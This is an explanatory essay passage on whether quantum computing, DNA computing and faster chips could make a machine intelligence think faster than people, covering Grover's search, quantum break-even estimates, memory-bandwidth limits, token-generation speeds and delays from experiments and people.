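What helps is interference. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so a program can arrange for those of wrong answers to cancel while that of the right answer grows. Lov Grover published a search method in 1996 that does this, and with four candidates the arithmetic is short:

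1. Each candidate starts with an amplitude of 1/2, and so a probability of 1/4.
2. The test flips the sign of the right answer's amplitude, making it −1/2. The probabilities have not changed yet.
3. The computer reflects every amplitude about their average, which is now 1/4. The wrong answers go from 1/2 to 0, and the right answer goes from −1/2 to 1.

A measurement now gives the right answer with certainty after a single test, while a conventional computer needs a little over two tests on average. With a million candidates, each amplitude starts at 1/1,000, and the amplitude of the right answer grows by about 2/1,000 per round at first. Grover's method needs about 785 rounds, compared with an average of 500,000 tests for a conventional search. In general, Grover's method takes about √N steps for N candidates.

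Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, proved that a quantum computer needs on the order of √N tests to search N candidates when the only way to learn about a candidate is to test it. With no clue to where the answer is, the computer has to spread its amplitude over all N candidates, so each has about 1/√N. A test flips the sign of the answer's amplitude, which moves the computer's state by only about 2/√N. After k tests, the state has moved by at most about 2k/√N. A measurement can't reliably detect the difference until this distance is close to 1, so k must be on the order of √N.

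The proof leaves open whether a quantum computer could exploit some hidden structure in hard problems such as Adleman's. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008), a survey, offers "little hope and no indication whatsoever" of this for the class of problems to which Adleman's belongs. Without such structure, a quantum computer would still need about 2^100 tests to search a map of 200 cities with 2^200 routes. It would not need an Earth's mass of DNA, but at a microsecond per test it would take more than two million times the age of the universe.

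### When a quantum computer breaks even

Taking fewer steps helps only if each step is not too slow. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, calculated how large the saving in steps has to be. All three did the work at Microsoft, which develops quantum computers, and they deliberately made assumptions that favour the quantum machine.

Much of the slowness comes from correcting errors. Qubits are so easily disturbed that a good one fails in about one operation in a thousand. Engineers therefore spread each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and check them constantly. At the level of protection that Hoefler and colleagues chose, one logical qubit takes about 1,900 physical qubits. Their imagined future machine has 10,000 logical qubits, or about 19 million physical ones, and takes 10 microseconds for each logical operation. Its speed at multiplication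 follows in three steps:

1. To multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers, the machine has to multiply their 10-bit fractional parts. This takes 200 operations in sequence, or 2 milliseconds.
2. Each multiplier occupies about 474 logical qubits, most of them preparing special states that the operations use up. The machine therefore has room for 21 multipliers.
3. At 500 multiplications per second each, the 21 multipliers perform 10,500 per second.

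A conventional chip designed for the task, with as many transistors as NVIDIA's A100, would perform 5.5 × 10^14 per second, or 52 billion times as many.

Some quantum programs, such as Grover's search, need N evaluations of a function where a conventional program needs N^2. For such a program, the two machines take the same time when N is 52 billion, because the quantum machine's saving in evaluations then offsets its lower speed. Reaching this break-even point takes 58 days if each evaluation is a single multiplication, and about 160 years if each takes a thousand. Rubin can do about 2 × 10^15 such multiplications per second, which would raise the 58 days to seven months.

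Hoefler and colleagues considered a quantum computer practical if it could break even within a million seconds, or about 12 days. The table shows how much work each evaluation can involve if the machine is to meet that deadline. A cubic speedup means that the conventional program needs N^3 evaluations, and a quartic speedup means N^4.

| Speedup | 16-bit multiplications per evaluation | Simple logical operations per evaluation |
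|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.2 | 68 |
| Cubic | 45,800 | 12.5 million |
| Quartic | 2.8 million | 712 million |

A quadratic speedup is therefore too small for nearly any useful function. The conventional chip's advantage shrinks if the function's steps must run one after another, because the chip can't then use its many circuits in parallel. But even if the chip could perform only one operation per clock tick, which Hoefler and colleagues call extremely unrealistic, the speedup would be large enough only if each evaluation involved no more than several thousand multiplications.

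*Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a report on a workshop of American research centres, says that current quantum technology is unlikely to achieve faster elementary operations, so any advantage has to come from needing fewer of them.

### Which problems have larger speedups

For a few kinds of problem, the best known quantum methods are exponentially faster than the best known conventional ones. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm factors large numbers, which would break much of the encryption in use today. Quantum computers can also simulate molecules and materials, which follow quantum rules, and Hoefler and colleagues consider this the most promising use. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) adds the task of finding local energy minima of a quantum system. Finding the lowest energy overall is probably hard even for a quantum computer.

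Neither running nor training a neural network is known to belong on this list. Running one means doing a fixed series of multiplications on billions of learned weights, so there is nothing to search for. Most of this work is linear algebra, and a quantum method can solve certain large systems of linear equations with an exponential speedup, but only if the computer doesn't have to load the matrix from memory or output the whole solution. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their machine could take in at most one gigabit per second, a ten-thousandth of the conventional chip's rate. At that rate, loading the 4-bit weights of a model with 49 billion active parameters would take more than three minutes for each token, while Rubin's memory can deliver them in 1.3 milliseconds.

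Hoefler and colleagues place many current approaches to training among the problems with only quadratic speedups, which they call likely dead ends. Their verdict applies to known quantum algorithms, and someone may find better ones. But an apparent quantum advantage can also shrink when someone finds a better conventional algorithm. In 2016 two researchers published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that seemed exponentially faster than any conventional method. Two years later Ewin Tang found a conventional algorithm that removed the exponential gap.

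### Error correction and machine learning since 2025

Error correction has made progress. In 2025, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that 101 physical qubits on their Willow chip stored one logical qubit with an error rate of 0.143% per error-correction cycle. Larger groups of qubits made fewer errors, and each step up in the size of the code cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. This is important because with worse qubits, adding more of them would have added more errors than it corrected.

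If the trend continued without better physical qubits, a logical qubit would need 1,457 of them to reach an error rate of one in a million, and about 8,000 to reach one in a trillion. Small improvements in the physical qubits would lower these numbers considerably. The experiment only stored a logical qubit, and calculating with many is harder.

Better algorithms have also reduced the requirements. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number, a common size in encryption, would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week.

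Quantum computers are still far from the scale needed for useful calculations. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) expects the first practical advantages at 10^6 to 10^9 quantum operations and broad ones, in fields such as chemistry and materials science, at 10^9 to 10^12. Recent experiments that sample the output of random circuits have used only a few thousand. *A Framework for Quantum Advantage* (2025) notes that quantum processors can already perform accurate calculations too large for a conventional computer to simulate by brute force. However, cleverer conventional methods can sometimes match these results, as they later did for a calculation on a two-dimensional model of magnets.

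Most research on quantum machine learning concerns quantum circuits with adjustable settings, which are trained much like neural networks. In many such circuits, the effect of changing any one setting shrinks exponentially as qubits are added, so it becomes very hard to detect which changes improve the result. Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in 2025 that the common designs that avoid this problem are also simple enough for conventional computers to simulate, sometimes after an initial round of quantum measurements. This would remove most of the reason to run them on a quantum computer.

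Researchers at Google and Caltech found exceptions in the same year. They designed generative models that are easy to train but hard to simulate, and demonstrated them on a 68-qubit processor. The models learned probability distributions produced by quantum circuits, which is strong evidence that quantum computers can have an advantage in learning about quantum processes. The result doesn't establish an advantage for text, images or other ordinary data, the kind a machine would need in order to match most human abilities.

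### Kurzweil's use of DNA and quantum computing

Kurzweil describes the next paradigm as massively parallel computing in three dimensions, and DNA computing fits that description almost literally. It fills a volume with tiny elements that work simultaneously and each use little energy. But his argument also requires elements much faster than synapses, and DNA reactions are thousands of times slower than synapses.

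Quantum computing fits his description less well, because quantum computers get their power from interference instead of from large numbers of fast elements. The machine that Hoefler and colleagues imagined would do ordinary arithmetic at about 2 × 10^4 FLOP/s, counting each multiply-add as two operations. Matching even Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain would take about 50 billion of these machines. The comparison would be different if the brain relied on quantum effects, as Penrose and Hameroff propose, but the evidence is against that.

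The earlier transitions in Kurzweil's history of computing were also easier. Transistors could replace vacuum tubes because they did the same switching faster and with less power, so engineers could keep their designs and programs. Neither DNA nor qubits can take over a neural network's multiplications in this way. A machine intelligence could still use a quantum computer for chemistry and DNA for archival storage, while doing its thinking on other hardware.

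## Whether faster hardware means faster thought

Circuits in ordinary chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. Several writers have concluded that a machine intelligence built from such chips could think faster than a person by about the same factor. This follows only if a thought takes about as many consecutive steps in the machine as in the brain, and if the machine can carry out each step as soon as the last one ends.

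### The argument from switching speed

Kurzweil imagined scientists a million times more intelligent than today's who also think a million times faster, and he expected them to produce a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is 114 years, so the extra speed alone accounts for the century.

Nick Bostrom compares the speed of brains and computers in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a processor runs at about 2 GHz, ten million times as fast. Signals also travel much faster in machines. A brain must be smaller than about a tenth of a cubic metre for a signal to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds, whereas an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. A designer can use faster signals to build a larger mind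 or a faster one.

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the speeds of transistors and neurons. Transistors switch billions of times per second and fast neurons fire about a hundred times, a ratio of at least ten million. They argue that even if reproducing one spike took 1,000 transistor operations in a row, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person.

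Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if a neuron's decision to fire needed many more than 1,000 transistor operations in sequence. Critics objected that a neuron does far more work than that, but they count only operations that must follow one another, and any number of transistors can work in parallel at each step. Their estimate is reasonable for a machine with separate circuits for each neuron, but nobody has built one on the scale of a brain. A GPU uses the same circuits for billions of different weights, which it has to fetch from memory.

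In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study of the limits of CMOS chips, estimates how fast a language model runs on NVIDIA's A100. Even the nearest cache takes about 30 clock cycles to reach, and the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. A multiplication large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers needs at least 200 multiplications in a row for each token, so it takes about 20 milliseconds per token and writes about 50 tokens per second. Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

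### Cannell's thousand copies

Cannell accepts that the brain is about a million times slower than a computer, but he thinks running slowly makes good use of limited energy. He argues that low voltage doesn't explain the slowness. The highest clock rate of a silicon transistor is roughly proportional to (V − V_t)²/V_t, where V is the supply voltage and V_t is the voltage at which the transistor switches on. If V and V_t are 1 and 0.5 volts for a chip and 0.07 and 0.055 volts for a neuron, a transistor at the neuron's voltages would be only about 120 times slower, and a 1 GHz chip would still run at about 8 MHz. Because the formula describes transistors rather than ion channels, it shows how fast an engineer could make a chip at those voltages but doesn't establish how fast evolution could have made cells.

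According to Cannell, a fixed amount of power can move only a fixed amount of data per second between memory and the circuits that compute. A machine that can move 10^14 bytes per second can read a memory of 10^14 bytes once per second or a memory of 10^8 bytes a million times per second. The brain has a large, slow memory. He argues that this is better than a small, fast one because learning requires enough memory to store what a mind has experienced.

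*Brain Efficiency* estimates that a GPU made in 2021 could do the arithmetic of a brain-sized network at the brain's pace, but had less than a thousandth of the memory. On these figures, holding the network would take about 1,000 GPUs. Because each weight they fetched could serve every copy, together they could run 1,000 copies of the same mind at about the speed of a brain, but they could not use the same arithmetic to run one copy 1,000 times faster.

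In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom expected processing speed rather than memory to limit brain simulations, because computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. But Nvidia's Rubin GPU has only one byte for every 14,000 16-bit operations per second.

A thousand copies of a mind are not equivalent to one mind running a thousand times faster. In the same essay, Bostrom excludes the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence, partly because nobody can hold a conversation with it in real time. Copies can divide up a large project, but if each step depends on the one before, every copy has to wait for the previous step to finish.

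### How often a machine can read its memory

Cannell's argument depends on a ratio that is easy to calculate. Suppose a network has W bytes of weights spread over n chips, and each chip has a memory of C bytes and a memory bandwidth of B bytes per second. If every weight takes part in every step, then:

1. The chips read in parallel, so reading all the weights once takes W/(n × B) seconds.
2. The network can therefore complete at most n × B/W steps per second.
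3. If the weights fill the memory, W equals n × C, and the limit becomes B/C.

The number of chips cancels out, so a thousand full GPUs are no faster than one. The table applies the formula to the manufacturers' specifications.

| Chip | Bandwidth, terabytes per second | Memory, gigabytes | Full readings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 (2017) | 0.9 | 16 | 56 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 3.35 | 80 | 42 |
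| NVIDIA B200 | 8 | 192 | 42 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 19.2 | 288 | 67 |
| Groq's first chip, on-chip memory | 80 | 0.23 | 350,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3, on-chip memory | 21,000 | 44 | 480,000 |

Some versions of the B200 have slightly less memory and bandwidth, which hardly affects the ratio between the two. That ratio has barely changed for GPUs in almost a decade, because engineers have increased memory and bandwidth together.

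Cannell estimates that one step in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, or 100 steps per second, which is long enough for a group of neurons to combine a few spikes and pass on the result. A set of Rubin GPUs with their memory full of weights could run 67 steps per second. With 4-bit weights, each weight fetched from memory could serve about 450 copies of the model before arithmetic became the bottleneck. Cannell's picture of many copies running at roughly brain speed therefore still fits current hardware.

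The last two chips in the table keep their weights in SRAM, a fast type of memory on the same silicon as the circuits that compute. SRAM takes up much more room per bit than the DRAM in a GPU's memory stacks. The company Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer about 21 centimetres on a side, which still holds only 44 gigabytes. At one byte per synapse, the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would fill 2,300 to 23,000 wafers. Each wafer's system uses about 23 kilowatts, so together they would use roughly 50 to 500 megawatts.

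### Spreading one mind over more chips

The limit of B/C applies only when the memory is full. If engineers spread the same weights over a thousand times as many GPUs, each GPU has a thousandth as much to read and finishes in a thousandth of the time. The extra GPUs can therefore speed up a single copy, though most of their memory would be empty and they would do far less total work than if they served many copies. In the discussion of his essay, Cannell said that a million GPUs could not speed up a network that fits on a thousand and would only run more copies, but this is wrong as a statement about memory bandwidth.

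Communication between chips eventually stops the speedup. The chips have to exchange results before they can start the next step, and this takes time however little each chip has to read. Kozyrakis (2025) concluded in *LIMINAL*, a study of hardware limits at NVIDIA, that fast memory is of little use unless each exchange takes around a microsecond. At that speed, a model with 200 exchanges per token would spend 0.2 milliseconds on them, which would limit it to 5,000 tokens per second. At 10 microseconds per exchange, the limit would be 500.

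The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for a mind the size of a brain. At the low end of the memory range, the weights fill about 350 Rubin GPUs, and reading them takes 15 milliseconds. With 350,000 GPUs, it takes 15 microseconds. A hall for that many GPUs might be 500 metres across, a distance light in glass fibre covers in 2.5 microseconds. If an exchange takes 5 microseconds, including the switches along the way, each step takes 20 microseconds. The system would then run 50,000 steps per second, 500 times the brain's pace, and draw 630 to 800 megawatts. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes one exchange per step and enough capacity to carry all the messages. It also assumes that someone has the right software. But it suggests that a very large data centre could run such a mind several hundred times faster than the brain, which one would not expect from Cannell's thousand copies.

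### Reading only the weights that matter

A step doesn't have to use every weight, because a synapse in the brain is idle unless a spike arrives. At Carlsmith's rates of 0.1 to 1 event per synapse per second, only 0.1% to 1% of synapses receive a spike in any 10-millisecond step. A machine that fetched only those weights would move 100 to 1,000 times less data. GPUs can rarely do this well, because they read memory in blocks and those weights are scattered.

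Many language models use a coarser version of the same idea, dividing their parameters into large groups, called experts, and using only a few for each token. Trinity Large, which uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, would fit on one Rubin GPU in 4-bit numbers. Reading all its parameters for each token would limit it to 96 tokens per second, but reading only the active ones raises the limit to about 2,950.

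This saving is largest for a single text. When a GPU serves many users at once, their texts use different experts, so it reads most of the parameters. The GPU also has to read each text's own stored results from earlier tokens, which grow with the length of the text.

Engineers can also get more than one token from each pass. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all together, keeping the guesses up to the first mistake. This works well when the text is predictable. Memory therefore limits how often the model can complete a pass, but tokens can arrive somewhat faster than that.

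### Power for a faster brain

Cannell estimates that a machine that worked like the brain at 1 GHz would use 10 megawatts. The largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, so one of them could power dozens of such machines. But the heat would be hard to remove from a machine the size of a brain, because 10 megawatts is about 16 times what water flowing at one metre per second could carry away. A commenter on Cannell's essay calculated that water flowing at 100 metres per second, through pipes with a total cross-section of 100 square centimetres, could remove 400 megawatts. Pushing water through narrow channels at that speed would take very high pressure.

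The machine doesn't have to be that small. With ordinary cooling, electronics that use 10 megawatts could fill a hall 20 metres wide. Messages in glass fibre would cross the hall in 100 nanoseconds, which is still 10,000 to 50,000 times faster than the brain's fastest axons carry signals across the neocortex. A machine spread out to stay cool therefore couldn't run thoughts that involve the whole machine a million times faster than the brain, but the speedup could still be very large.

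However, Cannell's figure of 10 megawatts is for a machine that computes where it stores its weights, as synapses do, whereas a GPU has to move its weights. He calculates that fetching 10^15 bits over 3 centimetres takes about 3,000 joules. At 100 steps per second, a single copy would therefore need 300 kilowatts for fetching alone. It would need 300 megawatts at a thousand times that speed and 300 gigawatts at a million times. Fetching only the active weights would cut the last figure to between 0.3 and 3 gigawatts. A thousandfold speedup may be feasible for machines that work like today's GPUs, but a millionfold speedup is out of reach.

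Even so, electricity is cheap compared with wages, as Byrnes argued. Cannell himself estimated that each of his thousand copies would need about $2,000 per year for power and cooling, and put hardware rental at $5,000 to $20,000. One commenter compared the brain to a bird, which flies efficiently. An airplane wastes fuel but can still fly faster, because fuel is easy to get.

The low price depends on many copies sharing the power needed to fetch the weights, though. Split among a thousand copies, the 300 kilowatts come to 300 watts each, but a copy running alone uses all 300 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $30 for every hour of thought at brain speed. Running the copy a thousand times faster costs $30,000 per hour and produces a thousand hours of thought, so the price per hour of thought stays the same. A company might gladly pay that for urgent work by an outstanding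 engineer, but for routine work it would do better to run many slow copies.

### Circuits for every connection

An engineer who works on AI chips answered Erdil with a design that avoids fetching weights. Each weight has its own multiplier, just as each connection in the brain has its own synapse. A machine built this way for GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 contains. He estimated that it could run one to two million times faster than the brain, which he assumed runs at 1 to 2 kHz.

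Erdil replied that the machine's size would slow it down. If a brain needed 10^15 multipliers, they would cover about 2 square kilometres of silicon, and light takes more than 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre. A single clock for the whole machine could therefore run at no more than about 300 kHz, which is 300 times the engineer's rate for the brain. The engineer answered that the machine would consist of many chips, each with its own fast clock, and that neighbouring chips would handle successive layers. This keeps all the chips busy when they have a stream of separate inputs, but it helps much less with a single chain of thought, because each pass must cross the machine before the next can begin.

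Erdil's figure is for flat silicon. He acknowledged that engineers could stack the circuits if the clock were slow enough to keep them cool, and he considered the proposal speculative but possible. The engineer who proposed it thought nobody would build it soon, because companies earn more from slower machines that share their circuits among many users.

### Thoughts that take many steps

The arguments so far compare machines and brains doing the same task in the same way. Bostrom points out that neurons are so slow that anything the brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred steps in a row. A machine doesn't have this limit and might use methods that a brain could never run.

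Cannell argues, however, that physics favours parallel machines. A computer that executes one instruction at a time gains little from extra transistors, while a parallel one can use them all. He calculates that the best parallel device 10 centimetres square could be up to 10^16 times as powerful as a purely serial one. He also points out that ordinary processors use tens of billions of transistors for a few dozen cores whose clocks are hardly faster than a GPU's.

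A commenter on Cannell's essay answered with the example of a sine function. A program that must compute a sine in two clock cycles has to look up the answer in a huge table. With ten cycles, it can do a little arithmetic and use a much smaller table. With two hundred, it can calculate the answer with almost no table. Perhaps the brain also uses an enormous amount of memory because it has time for so few steps. In that case, a fast machine could reach the same results with a smaller network, which would also be quicker to read.

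Cannell's argument is a good reason not to build a mind as one long serial program, but it doesn't show that serial steps are useless. The commenter suggested combining a large parallel network with a small, fast serial processor. Current AI systems work somewhat like this when they write a program and run it on an ordinary computer. This already gives them the full benefit of a gigahertz clock for tasks such as searching a database or multiplying long numbers. Nobody knows how much of human-level thinking would benefit as much from being rewritten as ordinary programs.

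Cannell also argues that the brain uses close to the smallest possible number of steps, because people recognise complex scenes in a dozen to a hundred steps. If so, a machine could hardly think faster than an artificial brain running at the same clock rate. Language models are consistent with this, as they take about 200 steps to produce a token, while a person speaking has time for about 28 of Cannell's steps per token. But evolution has worked on vision for hundreds of millions of years, and the brain's methods for algebra or law may be much further from the minimum.

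### How fast machines write and people act

Token speeds give the most direct evidence of what current machines achieve, and phones provide the simplest check of how memory limits those speeds. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* calculates that a phone with a memory bandwidth of 77 gigabytes per second can generate at most 19 tokens per second from a model with 8 billion 4-bit parameters, which take up 4 gigabytes. Current phones come close to that limit.

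GPUs with faster memory use a smaller share of that memory's speed when generating text. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) compares measured speeds with the limit set by memory speed for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each generating one text at a time. NVIDIA's L4, a small GPU with slow memory, reached 78% of the limit with one of the models and a short text. The H100 reached only 30%. Its memory is about 11 times as fast as the L4's, but it generated roughly 60 tokens per second, only about 4 times as many. The time the GPU needs to start each operation hardly shrinks when the memory gets faster, so it takes up a larger share of the total time.

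Engineers have since gone much further by combining chips and designing software for speed. In May 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 1,038 tokens per second for one user of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on eight B200 GPUs. Maverick uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and NVIDIA sped it up with speculative decoding. The same firm measured 2,522 tokens per second for the model on Cerebras hardware. In February 2026 OpenAI released a small coding model that runs on Cerebras chips and, according to OpenAI, writes more than 1,000 tokens per second. That month Taalas, a Canadian company, claimed about 17,000 tokens per second for a model with 8 billion parameters whose weights are built permanently into the chip, much as Erdil's critic had proposed.

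For comparison, people speak at about 160 words per minute, or 3.6 tokens per second if a token is three quarters of a word.

| Writer or speaker | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|
| Person speaking | 3.6 | 1 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, one H100 | 60 | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, eight B200s | 1,038 | 290 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Cerebras | 2,522 | 700 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, Taalas (company's claim) | 17,000 | 4,700 |

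Erdil's limit of 50 tokens per second thus applied to the services of his time rather than to GPUs in general. Kozyrakis calculated that future hardware can easily exceed 2,000 tokens per second per user, but that reaching 10,000 would take smaller models, shorter texts or better algorithms. Taalas's claim fits that forecast because its model is far smaller than the leading ones.

Human behaviour is slow by engineering standards. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) measures its speed in bits per second, counting only the choices a person makes. A fast typist writes 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces 10 bits per second. Speech produces 13 bits per second.

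People also take in information slowly, so slow fingers and tongues do not explain the low rate of human cognition. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In one record of 12.78 seconds, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds. A cube has 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits, and the competitor took in about 12 bits per second. According to Scientific American, studies spanning nearly a century have found that human cognition runs at between 5 and 20 bits per second.

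Caltech Magazine contrasts the 10 bits per second of human behaviour with the 8 million bits per second of a high-quality video stream. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the stream describes every patch of the picture, while the 10 bits cover only what a person does with it. The units are more comparable for text. At five bits per word, Maverick on the eight GPUs wrote almost 4,000 bits per second, about 400 times the human rate. These rates don't measure how much the brain computes, since most of its work never shows up as a separate choice. But a machine can outpace people's visible behaviour with far less than a millionfold speedup.

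A model can also write quickly and still be slow to solve a problem. If it needs 100,000 tokens of intermediate steps, it takes 100 seconds at 1,000 tokens per second, and an expert may see the answer sooner. One commenter on Erdil's essay argued that whenever machines have learned to do a task at all, they have done it far faster than people. One reply was that the chess programs of 1997, running on an ordinary computer, could match the best players only with far more time. Another was that the advantage varies enormously between tasks. By its figures, a model writes about 20 times as fast as a person types, while a computer multiplies large numbers at least ten billion times as fast as a person.

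Cannell estimates that a Go professional trains for about ten years, so a machine that learned as much from each step and had a clock rate a million times faster than the brain's would reach professional level in five minutes. DeepMind's AlphaZero took about 30 hours, using many chips in parallel. That is about 3,000 times faster than the professional, but more than 300 times slower than the difference in clock rates would suggest.

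### What does not speed up with the hardware

The writer Kevin Kelly, whose objection *Superintelligence 6* summarizes, argues that faster thought would not accelerate progress very much because slower processes would soon hold it back. A standard formula from computing shows how strong this effect can be. If a project spends a fraction w of its time waiting for the outside world, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

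1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times faster. With 10% of the time spent waiting, thinking a thousand times faster speeds up the project 9.9 times. Thinking a million times faster raises this only to 10.

Kurzweil's scenario of a century of progress in an hour leaves almost no time to wait for experiments. At a millionfold speedup, a century of thought takes 53 minutes, so all the century's experiments would have to fit into the remaining seven minutes. His scientists are also a million times more intelligent, so they might need fewer experiments. But cells would still take hours to divide, and researchers would still have to wait five years to measure a drug's five-year effects.

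Yudkowsky had considered such delays. In one of his scenarios, a machine designs proteins, orders them from laboratories and has what it needs in about a week. At a millionfold speedup, that week would be more than 19,000 years of thought. He suggested that the machine would use the time to look for shortcuts, such as a faster courier or an existing technique that made the order unnecessary. This is a fair reply to the assumption that waiting times are fixed, since some waits exist only because people are slow or disorganised. But the machine would have to find its shortcuts with the information it already had, and more thinking would not give it measurements that nobody had made.

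Other people are a similar constraint. If someone takes ten seconds to ask a question, a mind running a thousand times faster waits the equivalent of almost three hours. The engineer who answered Erdil noted that robots don't remove the problem, because motors can't move a million times faster and a camera needs time to collect light. Machines that work mainly with other machines would wait much less, so the delay depends on how much of the work still involves people and physical objects.

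Faster hardware generates training data more quickly in some fields but not in others. AlphaZero could play millions of games of Go against itself because the game can be simulated on a computer, and a faster computer played more games per hour. Programming and formal proofs are similar, since a computer can check each attempt. A model learning to run a business or treat a chronic illness has to wait for the results of its decisions, however fast its hardware is. Running many copies lets it collect more results at once, but each result still takes as long to arrive.
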